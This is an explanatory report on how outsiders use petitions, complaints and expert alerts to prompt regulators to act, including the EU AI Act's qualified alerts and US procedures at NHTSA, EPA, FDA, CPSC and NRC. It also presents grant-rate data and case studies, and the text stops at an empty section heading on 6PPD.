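# Petitions, complaints and expert alerts: how outsiders can trigger regulatory scrutiny of AI systems

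## What can an outside expert formally ask a regulator to do?

Petitions, complaints and expert alerts are legal channels that let people outside government and industry report a danger to a regulator and ask it to act. In the United States, environmental groups, Native American tribes, scientists and consumers can use them to seek action on cars, chemicals, medicines, household goods and nuclear plants. Channels for AI systems are much newer. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows a panel of independent scientists to send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office. This office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Union's rules on general-purpose AI models. Most evidence about how such channels work over the long run comes from the older American procedures.

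An outside expert is a person or group with relevant knowledge who works for neither the regulator nor the company concerned. The type of submission they make heavily affects what they can get from a regulator. A petition is a formal request that the regulator must receive and, under most petition laws, answer. A complaint reports a suspected breach or harm, and the regulator can often set it aside without explaining why.

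The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, treats a letter about faulty brakes as a petition only if it has a heading that includes the word "Petition" and meets four other formal conditions. If the letter misses any of them, NHTSA treats it as ordinary correspondence and considers its suggestions at its discretion, under the Code of Federal Regulations, the compilation of US agencies' rules.

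### Why legislators invite alarms from outside

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained why a legislature might prefer to let outsiders report problems rather than pay for more inspectors. They were writing about how the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems on their own initiative by examining a sample of what agencies do. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot problems and take them to an agency, a court or Congress. Legislators who rely on patrols spend much of their effort where nothing is wrong and still miss any problem outside the sample. Fire-alarm oversight takes little of their effort because outsiders do the searching, and it brings in the problems voters care about.

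The argument applies fairly well to products too. NHTSA cannot test every car on every road, but a mechanic who sees the same part fail four times in a month has information that no inspection plan would have produced. However, people raise an alarm only if they are close enough to notice the problem and have enough at stake to act. Hazards that develop slowly, or that show up only in a company's own data, may never produce a petition. A regulator that relied on alarms alone would miss many hazards.

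Alarms can also help counter regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry's interests over the public's. Capture rarely needs bribery, because an agency that hears mainly from one side can drift towards that side even when everyone acts in good faith. A manufacturer may stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from one decision, hold most of the technical data and talk to the regulator every week, while a member of the public has a small stake and usually doesn't know that a decision is pending. A petition puts another view on the record, and a duty to publish reasons makes it harder for the agency to refuse quietly.

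Companies can file petitions too. The Environmental Protection Agency's running list of petitions about chemicals, *TSCA Section 21*, includes one from May 2025 in which the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, sought changes to a new rule on the solvent trichloroethylene. The council withdrew the petition that September.

### Investigate, make a rule, reopen a decision

The narrowest request is for an investigation of a particular product or company. Under title 49 of the U.S. Code, any interested person may ask the Secretary of Transportation to begin a proceeding to decide whether to order a recall, which requires a manufacturer to notify owners of a safety defect and fix it. Congress created that right in 1974, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles the petitions.

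Any person may similarly ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, under *Requests for action under this subpart* in the Code of Federal Regulations. If the NRC agrees, it can serve the plant's operator with an order that sets out the alleged violations or hazardous conditions. The Code's section on orders then requires the operator to answer under oath, normally within 20 days.

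In a rulemaking petition, the petitioner asks an agency to issue, change or repeal a general rule that applies across a whole field. Section 553(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules, creates this right for both executive and independent agencies. The Act defines a rule broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2020) includes guidance documents and policy statements in that definition, so an expert who thinks an agency's testing guidance is out of date could petition about that guidance alone.

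For chemicals, examining one product and making a rule are harder to tell apart. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, lets any person petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for rules that restrict a chemical, rules or orders that make companies test it, and rules that make them report information about it. In October 2020 six environmental and community groups asked EPA to make one company, Chemours, pay for health and environmental tests on 54 PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The groups said Chemours had released them from its plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina. Although the petition formally sought a testing rule or order, the groups were in substance asking for an inquiry into what one factory had put into the environment.

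The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines, sets almost no limit on the kinds of action people can request. Under *Initiation of administrative proceedings*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, an interested person may ask the agency to issue a regulation or order, to take any other administrative action, or to refrain from any of these.

An outsider can also ask some regulators to reconsider a decision, but the rules on new evidence differ. The FDA accepts requests for reconsideration within 30 days of a decision, but under *Administrative reconsideration of action*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the request may not contain new information. The petitioner has to show that the FDA overlooked or gave too little weight to something already in the file. A scientist with a new study must file a new petition. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which covers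 household goods from toys to furniture, does consider new evidence. Under *Procedure for Petitioning for Rulemaking*, in the same code, a party can refile a failed petition by showing that new or changed circumstances, or additional information, justify another look. At the NRC, the director of the responsible office decides the petition. The commissioners may review a refusal on their own initiative within 25 days, but they will not accept a request to do so.

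EPA refused the PFAS petition in January 2021. In March the groups asked it to reconsider, a step the statute does not mention. EPA agreed in September and later granted the petition. It said it reconsidered because of the change in administration and the resulting new policy priorities on PFAS. A new administration may therefore reverse an earlier refusal or grant.

### What the regulator owes in return

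A regulator may owe an outsider any of six duties, listed here from weakest to strongest: to receive the request, to reply to it, to reply by a fixed date, to give reasons for a refusal, to defend that refusal in court, and to investigate. A regulator can have a stronger duty without having all the weaker ones. For example, the NRC must give reasons for a refusal but has no fixed date for replying. The FDA must reply by a fixed date, but its reply doesn't have to include a decision.

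The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government but does not require the government to consider or answer petitions. One scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service called it "little more than the right to make a clamor". Courts have repeatedly read the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), however, as requiring agencies at least to respond to rulemaking petitions. The Act's legislative history indicates that Congress expected agencies to consider these petitions fully and promptly, and section 555(b) requires agencies to conclude matters "within a reasonable time". Agencies still have wide discretion over how they handle petitions, and in 2014 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, found that few had official procedures for doing so.

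A "reasonable time" to answer a petition can be many months. In *Consumers Making a Petition for Rulemaking*, its guide for the public, the CPSC warns that staff will generally need at least six months to evaluate a petition and make a recommendation before the commissioners decide. The agency also lists deferral as a possible outcome, although Congress gave it only the options of granting a petition, in whole or in part, or denying it. The NRC's staff guide, *Review Process for 10 CFR 2.206 Petitions*, sets internal goals of issuing a proposed decision on an uncomplicated petition in less than 120 days and a final one within 45 days of the end of the comment period. The regulation itself requires only that the agency act within a reasonable time.

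A fixed deadline avoids arguments over what "reasonable" means. EPA has 90 days to grant or deny a chemical petition, NHTSA has 120 days for a vehicle petition, and the FDA has 180 days to respond to most citizen petitions, the FDA's term for general petitions. The FDA's deadline is much less strict than it appears. Under *Citizen petition*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency can meet it by sending a "tentative response" explaining why it has not reached a decision, for instance because it has other priorities. If EPA misses its deadline, the petitioner can go to court as though EPA had denied the petition, but the section on vehicle petitions sets no consequence for a missed deadline.

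The duty to give reasons also varies in strength. Under section 555(e) of the APA, an agency that refuses a petition must briefly state its grounds, unless the refusal explains itself or repeats an earlier one. EPA and NHTSA must publish their reasons for refusing in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, where other experts and journalists can scrutinize them. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for consumer product safety rules* goes further for CPSC, which must give reasons for granting a petition as well as for denying one. If the commission refuses because an industry has its own voluntary standard, that standard must already exist; a promise to write one is not enough. The commission must also have determined that the standard is likely to remove or adequately reduce the risk, and substantial compliance with it must be likely.

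However, an agency's reasons for denying a petition need not address the hazard. NHTSA may consider its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning any resulting lawsuit. The FDA also considers its resources and priorities, and CPSC treats them as an important part of each factor it weighs. An agency can therefore lawfully deny an engineer's petition about a dangerous part solely because it has more urgent work, even if the engineer is right.

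Under nearly all these procedures, a petitioner who is refused must rely on ordinary judicial review, in which a court examines whether the agency acted lawfully and usually defers to it, especially over a refusal to enforce. The exception is section 21 of TSCA, the chemicals statute in title 15 of the U.S. Code. It gives the petitioner 60 days after a refusal, or after EPA's 90-day deadline passes, to sue in a federal district court, where the judge considers the petition de novo, meaning afresh and without deferring to EPA.

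The petitioner must then prove different things for different requests. To win a rule restricting a chemical, the petitioner must show that the chemical more likely than not presents an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. Costs don't count in judging whether the risk is unreasonable. A risk to a group that is especially exposed or susceptible can be enough.

Congress made it easier to petition EPA to require testing of a chemical than to restrict it. A petitioner seeking testing must show that EPA lacks the information for a reasoned evaluation of the chemical. It must also show either that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or that companies make it in substantial quantities and people or the environment are substantially exposed to it. This lower standard suits an outsider who has good grounds for worry but lacks the data to settle the matter.

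If the petitioner proves its case, the court must order EPA to begin the action requested, though it may let EPA wait if the agency is already acting on greater risks and lacks the resources to do both. The court may also award the costs of lawyers and expert witnesses, which matters to groups that could not otherwise afford a trial on toxicology. The petitioner does not need to have all its evidence when it files. In a suit over fluoride in drinking water, EPA tried to confine the petitioners to the material attached to their petition, and a federal court refused in its 2018 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Limit Review to the Administrative Record*.

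None of the six American procedures requires a regulator to open a full investigation just because an outsider asks. NHTSA's procedure comes closest, since the agency must carry out a technical review of every valid petition, but it can do this by reading the petition alongside the information it already has. It has to investigate only if it grants the petition.

### The six American procedures compared

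The table gives the rules as written. "Ordinary judicial review" means that the petition law creates no special right to sue, so a petitioner has to rely on general administrative law.

| Procedure | Who may file | What the petition must contain | Deadline | Duty on refusal | Access to a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General petition for a rule (APA, section 553(e)) | Any interested person; an agency may limit this to people whose interests the rule affects | The Act sets no contents; agencies may set their own | Reasonable time | Prompt notice with brief grounds, with narrow exceptions | Ordinary judicial review |
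| Vehicle petition (49 U.S.C. 30162) | Any interested person | Facts that the petitioner claims establish the need for a standard or recall order; a brief description of the order | 120 days | Publish reasons in the Federal Register | Ordinary judicial review |
| Consumer product petition (15 U.S.C. 2058(i); 16 CFR part 1051) | Any person | The product; facts establishing the need for a rule; an explicit request for rulemaking; a description of the rule | Reasonable time | Written reasons, with limits on relying on voluntary standards | Ordinary judicial review |
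| Chemical petition (TSCA, section 21) | Any person | Facts that the petitioner claims establish the need for the rule or order | 90 days | Publish reasons in the Federal Register | Suit within 60 days of refusal or missed deadline; de novo review |
| Nuclear enforcement petition (10 CFR 2.206) | Any person | The action requested and the facts behind it | Reasonable time | Written reasons to the petitioner | Ordinary judicial review; no appeal to the commissioners |
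| FDA citizen petition (21 CFR 10.30) | Any person, including non-citizens | The action requested; full factual and legal grounds; known unfavourable information; an environmental section; a signed certification | 180 days for most, but a tentative response is enough | Decision in the public file, with brief grounds under the APA | Ordinary judicial review of a final decision |

Almost anyone may file, but agencies screen filings using the requirements in the column on contents. The NRC will not accept "unsupported assertions of safety problems" or general opposition to nuclear power as grounds for action, and it handles requests that fail its criteria as regular correspondence. The FDA makes petitioners certify that they have included the representative data they know of that count against their petition, which should be easier for a careful scientist than for a campaigner.

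EPA's refusals help clarify what "facts" means in practice. In 2024 the Washington State Department of Ecology, which has its own technical staff, petitioned EPA to act on PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, in consumer products. EPA found that the petition was not specific enough and that the department had not established the need to amend the existing rule. EPA refused environmental groups' request for tests on polyvinyl alcohol, the plastic film around laundry pods, because they had not shown that the existing information was insufficient. It refused a petition about cosmetics and cigarettes because the relevant part of TSCA covers neither product. Besides being right about a danger, a petitioner must connect it to a power that the agency holds and to a particular use of that power.

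When NHTSA issues a new vehicle safety standard, the U.S. Code lets anyone adversely affected, including manufacturers, challenge it in a federal court of appeals within 59 days. Congress wrote no matching provision for people whose petitions for a standard or a recall fail.

### One vehicle defect petition, from filing to decision

Suppose a university engineer has examined a dozen cars of the same model and believes that a software fault can cut the power steering at speed. She writes to NHTSA's Administrator in English, under the heading "Petition", and gives her name and address. She sets out the facts that she thinks make a recall order necessary, such as her test results, and briefly describes the order, which would require the manufacturer to notify owners and correct the software. She doesn't need a lawyer or to own the car. If she sends the petition to the wrong address, it still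 counts, but NHTSA treats it as received only when someone discovers it and recognises it as a petition.

An Associate Administrator, who heads the relevant branch of the agency, then conducts the technical review. Staff analyse the engineer's material together with information that NHTSA already holds, and may collect more. They may also hold a public meeting, announced in the Federal Register, at which anyone interested can present views and evidence. The agency keeps a transcript, but nobody may cross-examine witnesses, so if the manufacturer's witnesses say that the fault is harmless, the engineer can contradict them but cannot question them.

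The Administrator then decides whether to grant the petition, considering resources, priorities and litigation prospects. NHTSA must notify the engineer of the decision within 120 days of receiving the petition. If it refuses, it has another 45 days to publish its reasons. A petition received on 1 March should get an answer by 29 June, and if the agency refuses on that last day, it has until 13 August to publish its explanation.

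If NHTSA grants the engineer's petition, its Office of Defects Investigation promptly opens an investigation. (If she had alleged that the car broke an existing safety standard, the case could have gone to the Office of Standards Enforcement.) A grant means that the agency will try to determine whether the defect exists, not that it agrees with her, and a recall order could come only after that. The engineer could not compel the manufacturer to do anything, but government investigators are now working on her question.

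If she had asked for a new safety standard covering all cars with electric power steering, a grant would have started a rulemaking, but a rule might not have followed. Rulemaking is slower and can stall at more points. When CPSC grants a petition, it publishes a notice that begins rulemaking. Before it can issue a safety rule, it must find, among other things, that the expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that the rule is the least burdensome way of adequately reducing the risk. CPSC tells petitioners to expect the process to take more than a year, even when the agency works very quickly.

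Chemical petitions show that a regulator can grant a petition and still do something very different from what the petitioner wanted. In August 2023 three Native American tribes asked EPA to ban 6PPD, a chemical in tyres, because of its risk to the environment. EPA granted the petition that November. A year later it issued an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to gather information before proposing a rule. The groups behind the PFAS petition wanted a panel of independent scientists to direct tests on 54 chemicals. EPA answered with its own national testing strategy, and the first round of test orders was to produce data covering 30 of them.

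## How often do petitions lead to action?

American regulators grant roughly one petition in five, and some of those grants produce no result. That figure is based mostly on petitions for new or amended rules. Counts of petitions that ask a regulator to investigate a particular car or nuclear plant are less complete, and the people who compiled them disagree about what counts as success.

### Rulemaking petitions at three agencies

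The fullest count comes from *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*, in which the legal scholar Daniel Walters (2019) traced all 290 rulemaking petitions that CPSC, NHTSA and the Food Safety and Inspection Service (which covers meat and poultry) received between 2000 and most of 2016. He chose these agencies partly because they make a lot of rules and partly because he could get their records. He left out EPA, which probably receives hundreds of petitions a year, because it keeps no public record of most of them.

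Walters read each petition, or the agency's description of it, then looked for a reply and any rule that followed. For CPSC and NHTSA, he usually searched the Federal Register by petition number, party name and key terms. He accepts that he may have missed some replies, so his figures may slightly understate how responsive the agencies were.

The agencies answered 175 of the 290 petitions and granted 63, or about 22% of all petitions and 36% of those answered. By the time the study ended, 40 petitions, or about 14%, had led to a final rule.

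The gap between 22% and 36% comes from the 115 petitions that had no answer. Some may have arrived too late in the study for the agency to reply, and agencies had probably refused others by doing nothing. If agencies eventually granted the unanswered petitions at the same rate as the answered ones, the overall rate would be 36%. If they granted none, it would stay at 22%. The eventual rate is probably closer to 22%. Petitioners filed more in the early years than in the later ones, and half of all replies came within 573 days, so many of the 115 had likely waited far longer than a reply normally takes.

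These totals include many petitions that don't warn of danger. About 40% of the petitions asked an agency to soften or repeal a rule, and a third asked only for technical changes. In 2007, for example, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers asked NHTSA to fix its list of child seats for airbag tests, because the listed seats were no longer made and carmakers could not buy them. Requests like this did better than ambitious ones. Among answered petitions, other things being equal, asking for a substantive change lowered the chance of a grant by 20 percentage points, while asking for less regulation raised it by 17. Petitions from businesses were also granted somewhat more often than those from others. A petition for a new safety rule therefore probably has less than a 36% chance of being granted, even if the agency answers it.

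One person's request can still lead to a rule. In January 2000 Justine May wrote to NHTSA about her recreational vehicle, whose tyres kept blowing out because they could not carry the weight of its appliances and fittings. The manufacturer had told her that no regulation required it to report how much weight the vehicle could carry. NHTSA took up her request and issued a rule on cargo capacity in December 2007.

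Petitions can have a large effect on what an agency does even when few succeed. About half of all rulemakings at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, start from a granted petition, according to research by David Nixon that Walters cites.

Other offices seem to do much worse than Walters's three agencies. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group, obtained an internal EPA analysis of petitions to the office that handles solid and hazardous waste. PEER's *EPA Is Graveyard for Rulemaking Petitions* reports that the office had fully addressed 2 of the 50 rulemaking petitions it had received since 1981. EPA had no record of formal action on 34 of them and could not find copies of those petitions. The numbers are EPA's, though PEER had its own petition before the agency at the time, which had gone unanswered for nearly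 two years. Industry groups had filed most of the 50, so campaigners were not the only ones neglected.

### Losing after a grant

Of the 63 petitions that the agencies granted in Walters's study, 23 had not produced a final rule by the end of the study period. Walters cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this, since many of the grants came in the last few years of his data and a rulemaking can take many years. Some of the 23 may have led to rules later, but a granted petition can also remain pending for years and never produce one.

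The best-known example concerns table saws. In 2003 the inventors of a safety brake that stops a spinning blade almost as soon as it touches skin petitioned CPSC to require this kind of protection on saws. They held patents on the technology, so they had a commercial interest in the rule. CPSC granted the petition in 2006, did not publish a proposed rule until 2017, and withdrew the proposal in 2025. Counts of granted petitions would include this one, even though there was still no rule 19 years after the grant. In a study that ended in 2016, the case would look the same as a slow rulemaking that later produced a rule.

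EPA abandoned another rule much faster. In August 2010 it granted a request from four groups to make companies hand over unpublished safety studies on cadmium, a toxic metal that had turned up in children's jewellery. EPA issued the rule on 3 December 2012. Eleven days later it told companies it was withdrawing the rule because parts of industry were confused about what it covered. Hansen (2024), in *TSCA Section 21 Petition Trends Pre- and Post-Lautenberg*, treats this part of the petition as ultimately rejected, although EPA had granted it and issued the rule.

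### Chemical petitions

Petitions under section 21 of TSCA, the chemicals statute, are easier to count, because EPA must decide them within 90 days and lists them publicly. Lorentz Hansen, a lawyer at a firm that specialises in chemical regulation, compared outcomes before and after Congress overhauled the statute in 2016 through the Lautenberg Act. EPA granted 4 of the 19 petitions filed from 2007 to 2015, and 2 of the 14 it decided from 2016 to June 2024.

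The grant rate was 21% in the first period and 14% in the second, but one more grant in the second would have made the rates equal. EPA granted another petition soon after Hansen finished counting. Seven groups had asked it in April 2024 to ban three PFAS that form when manufacturers treat plastic containers with fluorine, and that September, after granting the petition, EPA asked the public for information. In 2025 it refused a request from three environmental groups to ban hydrogen fluoride in oil refining.

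With these two decisions added, EPA had granted 3 of the 16 petitions it had decided since late 2016, according to its list as of 30 March 2026. Since 2007 it had granted 7 of 35, or 20%. This is close to the 22% of all petitions that succeeded at Walters's three agencies, even though EPA works to a strict deadline and leaves almost nothing unanswered. The deadline seems to have led EPA to refuse petitions that other agencies would have left unanswered, but not to grant more.

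EPA at first refused one of the three petitions it recently granted, which asked for tests on 54 PFAS. If only first answers are counted, EPA has granted 2 of 16 petitions since late 2016. By March 2026, none of the three grants had led to the bans or independently directed tests that the petitioners wanted.

Petitions for testing have done no better than other petitions, despite the lower standard of proof. Since late 2016 EPA has decided five: two on flame retardants, and one each on PFAS, waste from fertiliser production, and the plastic film around laundry pods. It refused all except the PFAS petition, each time because the petitioners had not shown that existing data were insufficient. Petitioners must apparently prove that nobody has done the testing they are asking for, which is difficult when companies may hold unpublished studies.

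Six more petitions had been withdrawn or were still pending. Between March and May 2025, companies and other groups filed five petitions asking EPA to loosen or reconsider its recent rules, then withdrew them all within four months. Petitioners may withdraw because they have lost hope or found a better route to the same result, so these cases count as neither successes nor failures. EPA received the sixth petition in January 2026 from an individual who wanted warning labels on laundry detergents, and it had not yet listed a decision.

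After EPA refused a 2016 petition on fluoride in drinking water, the groups behind it sued the agency.

### Nuclear petitions and the argument over success

Petitions to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ask for action against a particular plant or licence holder, so they are better evidence of how regulators respond to a specific warning than rulemaking petitions are. Their success rate ranges from about a third to almost zero, depending on how success is defined.

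The higher figure comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association. Its general counsel, Ellen Ginsberg, told the commissioners in February 2018 that 35% of petitions had led to new action by NRC staff. In *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process* (2018), she counted 412 petitions since 1975. The 35% combines 95 petitions that the NRC granted at least in part with 51 that it denied but whose subject it took some action on. The NRC denied the other 266.

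An earlier dispute shows how broadly "action" can be defined. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the NRC ordered American plants to improve their vents and monitoring of spent-fuel pools. During proceedings over those orders, a panel of the agency's judges asked staff to list every petition since 1975 that had led to the substantive relief requested. Staff listed 142 of 387 decisions, including cases in which they had denied the petition but had already acted on the problem.

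In its *Memorandum and Order* of June 2012, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board pointed out that the agency had granted only two of the 387 petitions in whole. One alleged that Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility, had breached antitrust conditions in its licences. The agency waited for a court to rule on related issues, then told the company to report on how it was complying with the ruling. The Board's judges said that nobody could call this substantive relief, and they ordered staff to produce a new list.

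Entergy, which operates nuclear plants, replied by citing four petitions that it said had won real relief. Pilgrim Watch (2012), a Massachusetts citizens' group, disputed all four. In one, petitioners had said that the US Army possessed and used depleted uranium without a licence. The NRC agreed and issued a notice of violation, but refused to impose a penalty. In another, the agency's inspectors confirmed a problem with steam safety valves and recorded two violations, but the NRC then denied the petitioner's requests for a shutdown and a fine. Pilgrim Watch was arguing its own side as a party to the case, but if its account is right, petitioners could prove their facts and get little more than a recorded violation.

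The success rate also depends on which petitions are counted. The total rose by only 25 between the staff's count in 2012 and Ginsberg's in 2018, yet outsiders filed 38 petitions in just four of those years, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017). The most likely explanation is that the longer-run totals include only petitions that reached a formal decision, not those that staff rejected at screening. If so, the share of all petitions that led to action is lower than 35%.

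The inspector general's auditors applied a much stricter standard to the 38 petitions from fiscal years 2013 to 2016, checking whether the NRC had issued an order in response. It had not done so for any of them. The auditors found that staff followed the agency's guidance but had trouble with it because some criteria for rejecting a petition were vague. For instance, staff could reject a petition if a "proceeding" on the issue was under way, but the guidance did not clearly define the term. The agency had also promised in 2003 to assess the petition process periodically, but its managers could not identify any formal assessments and its records showed none.

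Ginsberg thought it unreasonable to judge the process by orders, which she called the most extreme form of relief. She also said that petitions often raise problems that staff have already found and are addressing. Entergy had gone further in 2012, arguing that regularly needing to take the actions petitioners wanted would show a serious breakdown in the NRC's regulation. Entergy had a point, because a regulator with good inspectors should leave little for outsiders to find. But a regulator that ignored outsiders would also issue no orders. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the petitioners' safety claims were correct, and none of these counts includes such a check.

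A nuclear petition seems to have perhaps a one-in-three chance of coinciding with some response from the agency, and very little chance of getting the plant shut down or the licence changed. The petition may not have caused the response, since the staff's 2012 list included action that predated their decision on the petition.

### Vehicle defect petitions

Defect petitions to NHTSA are the clearest American example of outsiders asking for an investigation of one product. Nobody appears to have published a full count of how many petitions NHTSA has received, how many it has granted and how many recalls followed. Walters's NHTSA data cover only petitions for rules.

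The best partial count is more than a decade old. In a story carried by Claims Journal (2014), the Associated Press reviewed all 15 petitions that drivers had filed since 2010 and found that NHTSA had missed its deadline 12 times. The reporters focused mainly on delay and did not say how many of the petitions were granted or led to a recall.

The count does at least show that these petitions are rare, at three or four a year. Complaints are far more common. According to NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*, vehicle owners sent the agency about 76,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, and it opened 38 investigations. A single complaint is unlikely to start an investigation, but the ratio of these two numbers isn't a success rate, because hundreds of complaints may concern the same fault.

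A successful petition can lead to a very large recall. In November 2009 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked NHTSA to investigate fires in Jeeps with fuel tanks behind the rear axle, citing 12 fires and one death. NHTSA granted the petition more than nine months later, and its investigation had found 51 fire deaths by June 2013, when Chrysler announced a recall. Chrysler maintained that the vehicles were no worse than comparable ones, and its remedy was trailer hitches to protect the tank in low-speed crashes. The petition counts as a success at every stage, although the fix did not address high-speed crashes.

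NHTSA's denials help explain what a petition needs to be granted. Stout's *2017 Automotive Warranty & Recall Report* (2017), by a consultancy that advises car-parts suppliers, reproduces the agency's reasons for three denials in 2016. One petitioner blamed software for Toyotas that suddenly accelerated while parking. NHTSA answered that the brakes work independently of the throttle and can overpower the engine. Without some explanation of why the brakes had failed too, it saw no value in looking for causes other than a driver pressing the wrong pedal. Another petitioner alleged that the cabs of Volvo trucks swayed dangerously, but NHTSA found that this did not affect control of the vehicle. The third petition concerned coolant leaks that were ruining the transmissions of Nissan trucks. NHTSA accepted that the trucks could eventually lose power, but said it had rarely managed to get recalls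 for faults that gave drivers warning.

The test in all three cases was whether an investigation would probably end in a recall order. A petitioner can show that a part often fails in an unpleasant and expensive way and still be denied because drivers keep control of the vehicle.

### What a grant rate leaves out

Some petitions deserve to fail. In 2009 a petitioner asked EPA to ban certain natural rubber in tyres, partly on the theory that rubber allergies cause autism. EPA replied that nobody had established such a link, and that the technical standard the petitioner wanted it to apply did not exist. In 2012 the Center for Biological Diversity and other groups asked EPA to regulate lead ammunition. EPA had refused a similar request less than two years earlier on the ground that it lacked legal authority, and it said the new submission contained nothing new. Both refusals count the same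 as refusals of much stronger petitions, so an agency that received many petitions like these would have a low grant rate however open-minded it was.

Whether a petition succeeds also depends on how much the petitioner asks for. Carmakers can petition NHTSA to excuse them from recalling vehicles that break a safety standard in some trivial way, such as a misspelled label. Stout found that the agency had refused only six of these petitions in five years. These carmakers were asking for much less than someone who petitions the agency to investigate a fatal defect.

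Regulators also refuse petitions because someone is already working on the problem. When the climate scientist James Hansen and others asked EPA in 2022 to phase out greenhouse gas emissions under TSCA, EPA said it shared their concern but refused, partly because the government was already acting, or expected to act, under other powers. EPA also turned down a petition on lead fishing tackle, partly because states had restricted it themselves. Such refusals may do the public little harm if the other action happens. Granting a petition may also change little if the agency would have acted anyway.

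An agency can deny a petition and still act on the concern behind it. In 2008 EPA denied a petition for national limits on formaldehyde in pressed wood, but began a broader investigation of the health risks in response. In 2007 it refused every request in a petition about air fresheners. It then wrote to seven manufacturers to ask for voluntary information about their ingredients, and received replies. Lorentz Hansen counts both petitions as denials.

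Companies sometimes act on their own as well. Nissan extended the warranty on trucks with leaking coolant in 2010 and again in 2012, covering owners for up to ten years or 100,000 miles. A North Carolina consumer group petitioned NHTSA about the trucks in 2012, and NHTSA published its refusal in November 2016. The petition cannot have caused the first extension, which came before it, but it may have contributed to the second. To settle questions like this, a researcher would need to follow the product as well as the petition, and compare it with similar products that nobody had petitioned about.

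These statistics may miss the most dangerous defects. General Motors sold small cars with faulty ignition switches for years, and by August 2014 investigators and others had linked the switches to at least 13 deaths. NHTSA had received complaints about the cars throughout the previous decade, but nobody had filed a petition.

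## Do outside petitioners find real hazards?

Researchers have directly compared the problems chosen by outsiders and regulators in only one field, American endangered species law, and there the outsiders' choices were at least as serious as the regulator's own. Nobody seems to have run the same test on cars, chemicals or medicines, so the evidence for products comes from individual cases. In two well-documented cases, the tyre chemical 6PPD and the food dye Red No. 3, the petitioners had solid evidence, but the regulator already knew about it.

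### Species chosen by outsiders and by the agency

The Endangered Species Act lets anyone ask the US Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) to protect a species, and FWS can also choose species itself. Critics have long complained that petitions divert its biologists from the species that need them most. FWS made a similar argument in 2011, when it asked Congress to cap its spending on petitions. *A risky FWS proposal to limit ESA petitions* (2011), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, explains that FWS feared lawsuits over late or refused petitions would control its decisions. Congress did not adopt the cap.

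The complaint is unusually easy to test, because the threat to a species is the only lawful ground for protecting it. After listing a species, FWS scores how severe that threat is. In *Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts?* (2010), Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, and Berry Brosi, an environmental scientist then at Emory University, used these scores to compare species identified through petitions and lawsuits with those the agency had identified alone. They found that the species identified through petitions and lawsuits deserved protection at least as much.

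They repeated the test in 2012 on 913 land and freshwater species that FWS had listed since 1986. They counted a species as citizen-initiated if someone had petitioned for it, sued over it, or both. These species were more threatened than those the agency chose itself, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 2,000 samples (p = 0.0005). Lawsuits seem to account for much of the gap. Species that people had sued over were significantly more threatened than the rest (p = 0.003), but the difference for petitioned species was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). A lawsuit costs more than a petition, so groups may sue only over their strongest cases.

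The Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for property rights, objected that many petitioners really want to block building projects. The data give this some support, since the species outsiders chose were more likely than the agency's to conflict with development. This pattern isn't very stable, as it appeared for lawsuits in 2010 and for petitions in 2012. But among the species that did conflict with development, the outsiders' choices were more threatened than the agency's. In Legal Planet's *On "pretextual" listings of species for protection under the Endangered Species Act* (2012), Biber replied that motive doesn't matter under the Act, and that these species are in more danger largely because development destroys their habitat. An agency under political pressure might prefer not to list them. FWS declined a petition to list the Mojave Desert population of the desert tortoise,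 and listed it only after a lawsuit.

The comparison leaves out petitions that failed, because only listed species have threat scores. If outsiders had also filed hundreds of petitions for species in no danger, the threat scores would look the same. Brosi and Biber checked for this and found that FWS eventually listed a higher share of petitioned species than of species on its own candidate list, though differences in the data prevented a statistical test. They also checked whether FWS's threat scores were skewed by comparing them with a conservation organisation's ratings, and found no systematic difference.

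Even accurate petitions can overload the agency that has to check them. Nature (2012) reported that one petition from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, covered 53 amphibians and reptiles. Gary Frazer, who ran the endangered species programme at FWS, called citizen involvement essential but said that such "mega-petitions" could be a problem. The agency's experts on these animals were scattered across the country, and even the first review took substantial effort to coordinate.

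How far the result applies to products depends on why outsiders did so well. In Legal Planet's *Petitions, agency expertise and dispersed information in environmental law* (2010), Biber suggested that knowledge about species is widely dispersed, because many are at risk and very few people know much about any one of them. He thought petitions might also work for polluted waterways and damage by off-road vehicles, where the facts are similarly scattered.

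Car defects fit this explanation fairly well, since thousands of drivers and mechanics each see a small part of the problem. Chemicals fit it less well because, although a fish biologist can count dead salmon, the manufacturer may hold the best toxicity data on a compound. Outsiders don't face that problem with the desert tortoise, since no company holds unpublished studies on it. Product regulators also weigh costs and priorities and don't score every hazard on a common scale, so nobody could simply repeat the study with their records.

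### 6PPD and the salmon

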